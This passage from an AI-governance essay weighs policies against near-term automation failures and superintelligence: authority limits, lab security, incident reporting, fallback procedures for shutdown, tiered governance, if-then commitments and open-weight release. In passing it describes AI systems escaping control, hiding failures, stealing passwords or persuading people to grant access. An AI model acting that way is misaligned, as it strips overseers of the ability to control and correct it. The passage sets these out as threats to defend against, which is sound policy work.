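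Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to urgent harms while resources are limited. The argument relies heavily on the claim that general intelligence is far off, and on the lack of evidence at the time that AI agents could do research even as well as an ordinary technician. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude led in August 2026, though self-reported, make that claim much harder to defend. The essay's point that studying misalignment in present models might provide clues about controlling later ones has held up better.

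### Policies that help at several levels

Some policies are useful against both limited systems and superintelligence, so people can support them without agreeing on which danger is greater. Four of the most promising are below.

| Policy | Use against limited systems | Use against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Stop a program from cutting off payments or placing huge trades without a check | Keep weapons, money and power grids out of its direct reach |
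| Security of laboratories and infrastructure | Makes it harder to produce a pathogen or black out a city | Removes physical means it might use and makes it harder for a model to escape |
| Incident reporting | Shows which faults recur in different industries | May reveal deception or attempts to escape in earlier models |
| Fallback procedures | Keep hospitals and offices running during a failure | Make it possible to switch AI off without causing a disaster |

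Fallback procedures are perhaps the most underrated of the four. People can shut down an AI system only if they can manage without it. A country whose hospitals, food deliveries and electricity all depended on one system might leave it running even after officials had good evidence that it was dangerous. Practising running these services manually would reduce the harm from an ordinary outage and make a shutdown more credible.

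These policies are likely to weaken as AI becomes more capable. A permission system that reliably stops a fraud detector may not stop an agent that can steal passwords, and a superintelligence might persuade people to give it access. Incident reports also reveal little about systems that hide their failures. The four policies protect mainly against systems that people can still contain, and they might delay harm from others.

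Other policies serve mostly one level. Better appeals for benefit claimants and independent sensors in aircraft reduce the harm from unreliable automation. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes savant software less dangerous, because it becomes harder to turn a design into a living organism. Research on whether a model's stated goals are its real ones may matter enormously for a superintelligence, but it would not have helped with MCAS, which had no hidden goals. A sensible portfolio includes some policies aimed at a single level, because the shared ones leave gaps at both ends of the scale.

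### Tiered governance, resilience and restraint

Kasirzadeh proposes a tiered framework for organising such a portfolio. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and a coordinated emergency response. The framework combines this with a network of sector monitors for accumulative risks. She thinks separate systems for social and existential risks leave blind spots where harm can build up unnoticed.

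A capable agent would fall under both tiers. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the central body would investigate how the developer lost control of its agents, and the sector bodies would look for damage at the affected companies. If they shared information, a warning might take less time to reach someone who understood it than it did inside OpenAI. But Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who would have the final say when the tiers disagreed, among other important details. If the central tier covered only the most capable models, it would miss a simple program with authority over nuclear warnings.

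She also wants researchers to give equal attention to failures of superintelligence and to the way social risks compound. This would fill a gap, but the theory doesn't imply an equal split. The right division depends on the marginal value of work in each field, and it would change if one field became crowded or found an easy remedy.

Such a framework could include two policies, resilience and restraint. Resilience means making society better able to absorb a failure, through spare capacity, backups and trusted institutions. It helps against many dangers, including unforeseen ones, but it can't help after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Restraint means slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. It acts before the danger exists, which matters if humanity would get no second attempt at controlling a superintelligence. But it does little about models already in use,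 and it may fail if some countries or companies ignore it.

"If-then commitments", such as the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, are a middle way because they don't require anyone to predict when a model will cross a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ between developers and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want states to be able to verify and enforce the commitments, because commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

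### Where the priorities conflict

Better coordination can't remove every conflict between priorities. More capable AI is one cure for unreliable automation, as Domingos said, but research that makes models more capable may also bring superintelligence closer. Changing how organisations use AI avoids this problem, because adding a second sensor or making decisions easier to appeal makes a system safer without making any model more intelligent.

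Open access to AI models is a harder case. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Outside researchers can look for faults, small firms can compete with large ones, and a hospital can keep using the model if its supplier goes bankrupt. These advantages matter to someone worried about accumulated damage and dependence on a few companies, but they are smaller if everyone adopts the same open model, because its faults then spread everywhere.

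But users can also remove an open model's safeguards. If the model helps people design pathogens, publishing it could increase the number of people Sotos worries about. Publication also weakens central oversight, because no authority can watch every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor use limits on open models as their example of a policy that imposes large, uneven burdens, and they doubt that a speculative danger can justify it. Their objection is strongest for models that add little to what people can already do, and weaker where tests show that a model substantially helps with a biological or cyber attack, because the case for a limit then rests on measurements of an existing system.

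Publication is also hard to undo. A company that keeps a model closed can release it a year later if the fears prove exaggerated, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. So when the evidence about a highly capable model is unclear, there is reason to test it before publishing the weights, although the delay holds back researchers and small firms that would have used the model in the meantime.
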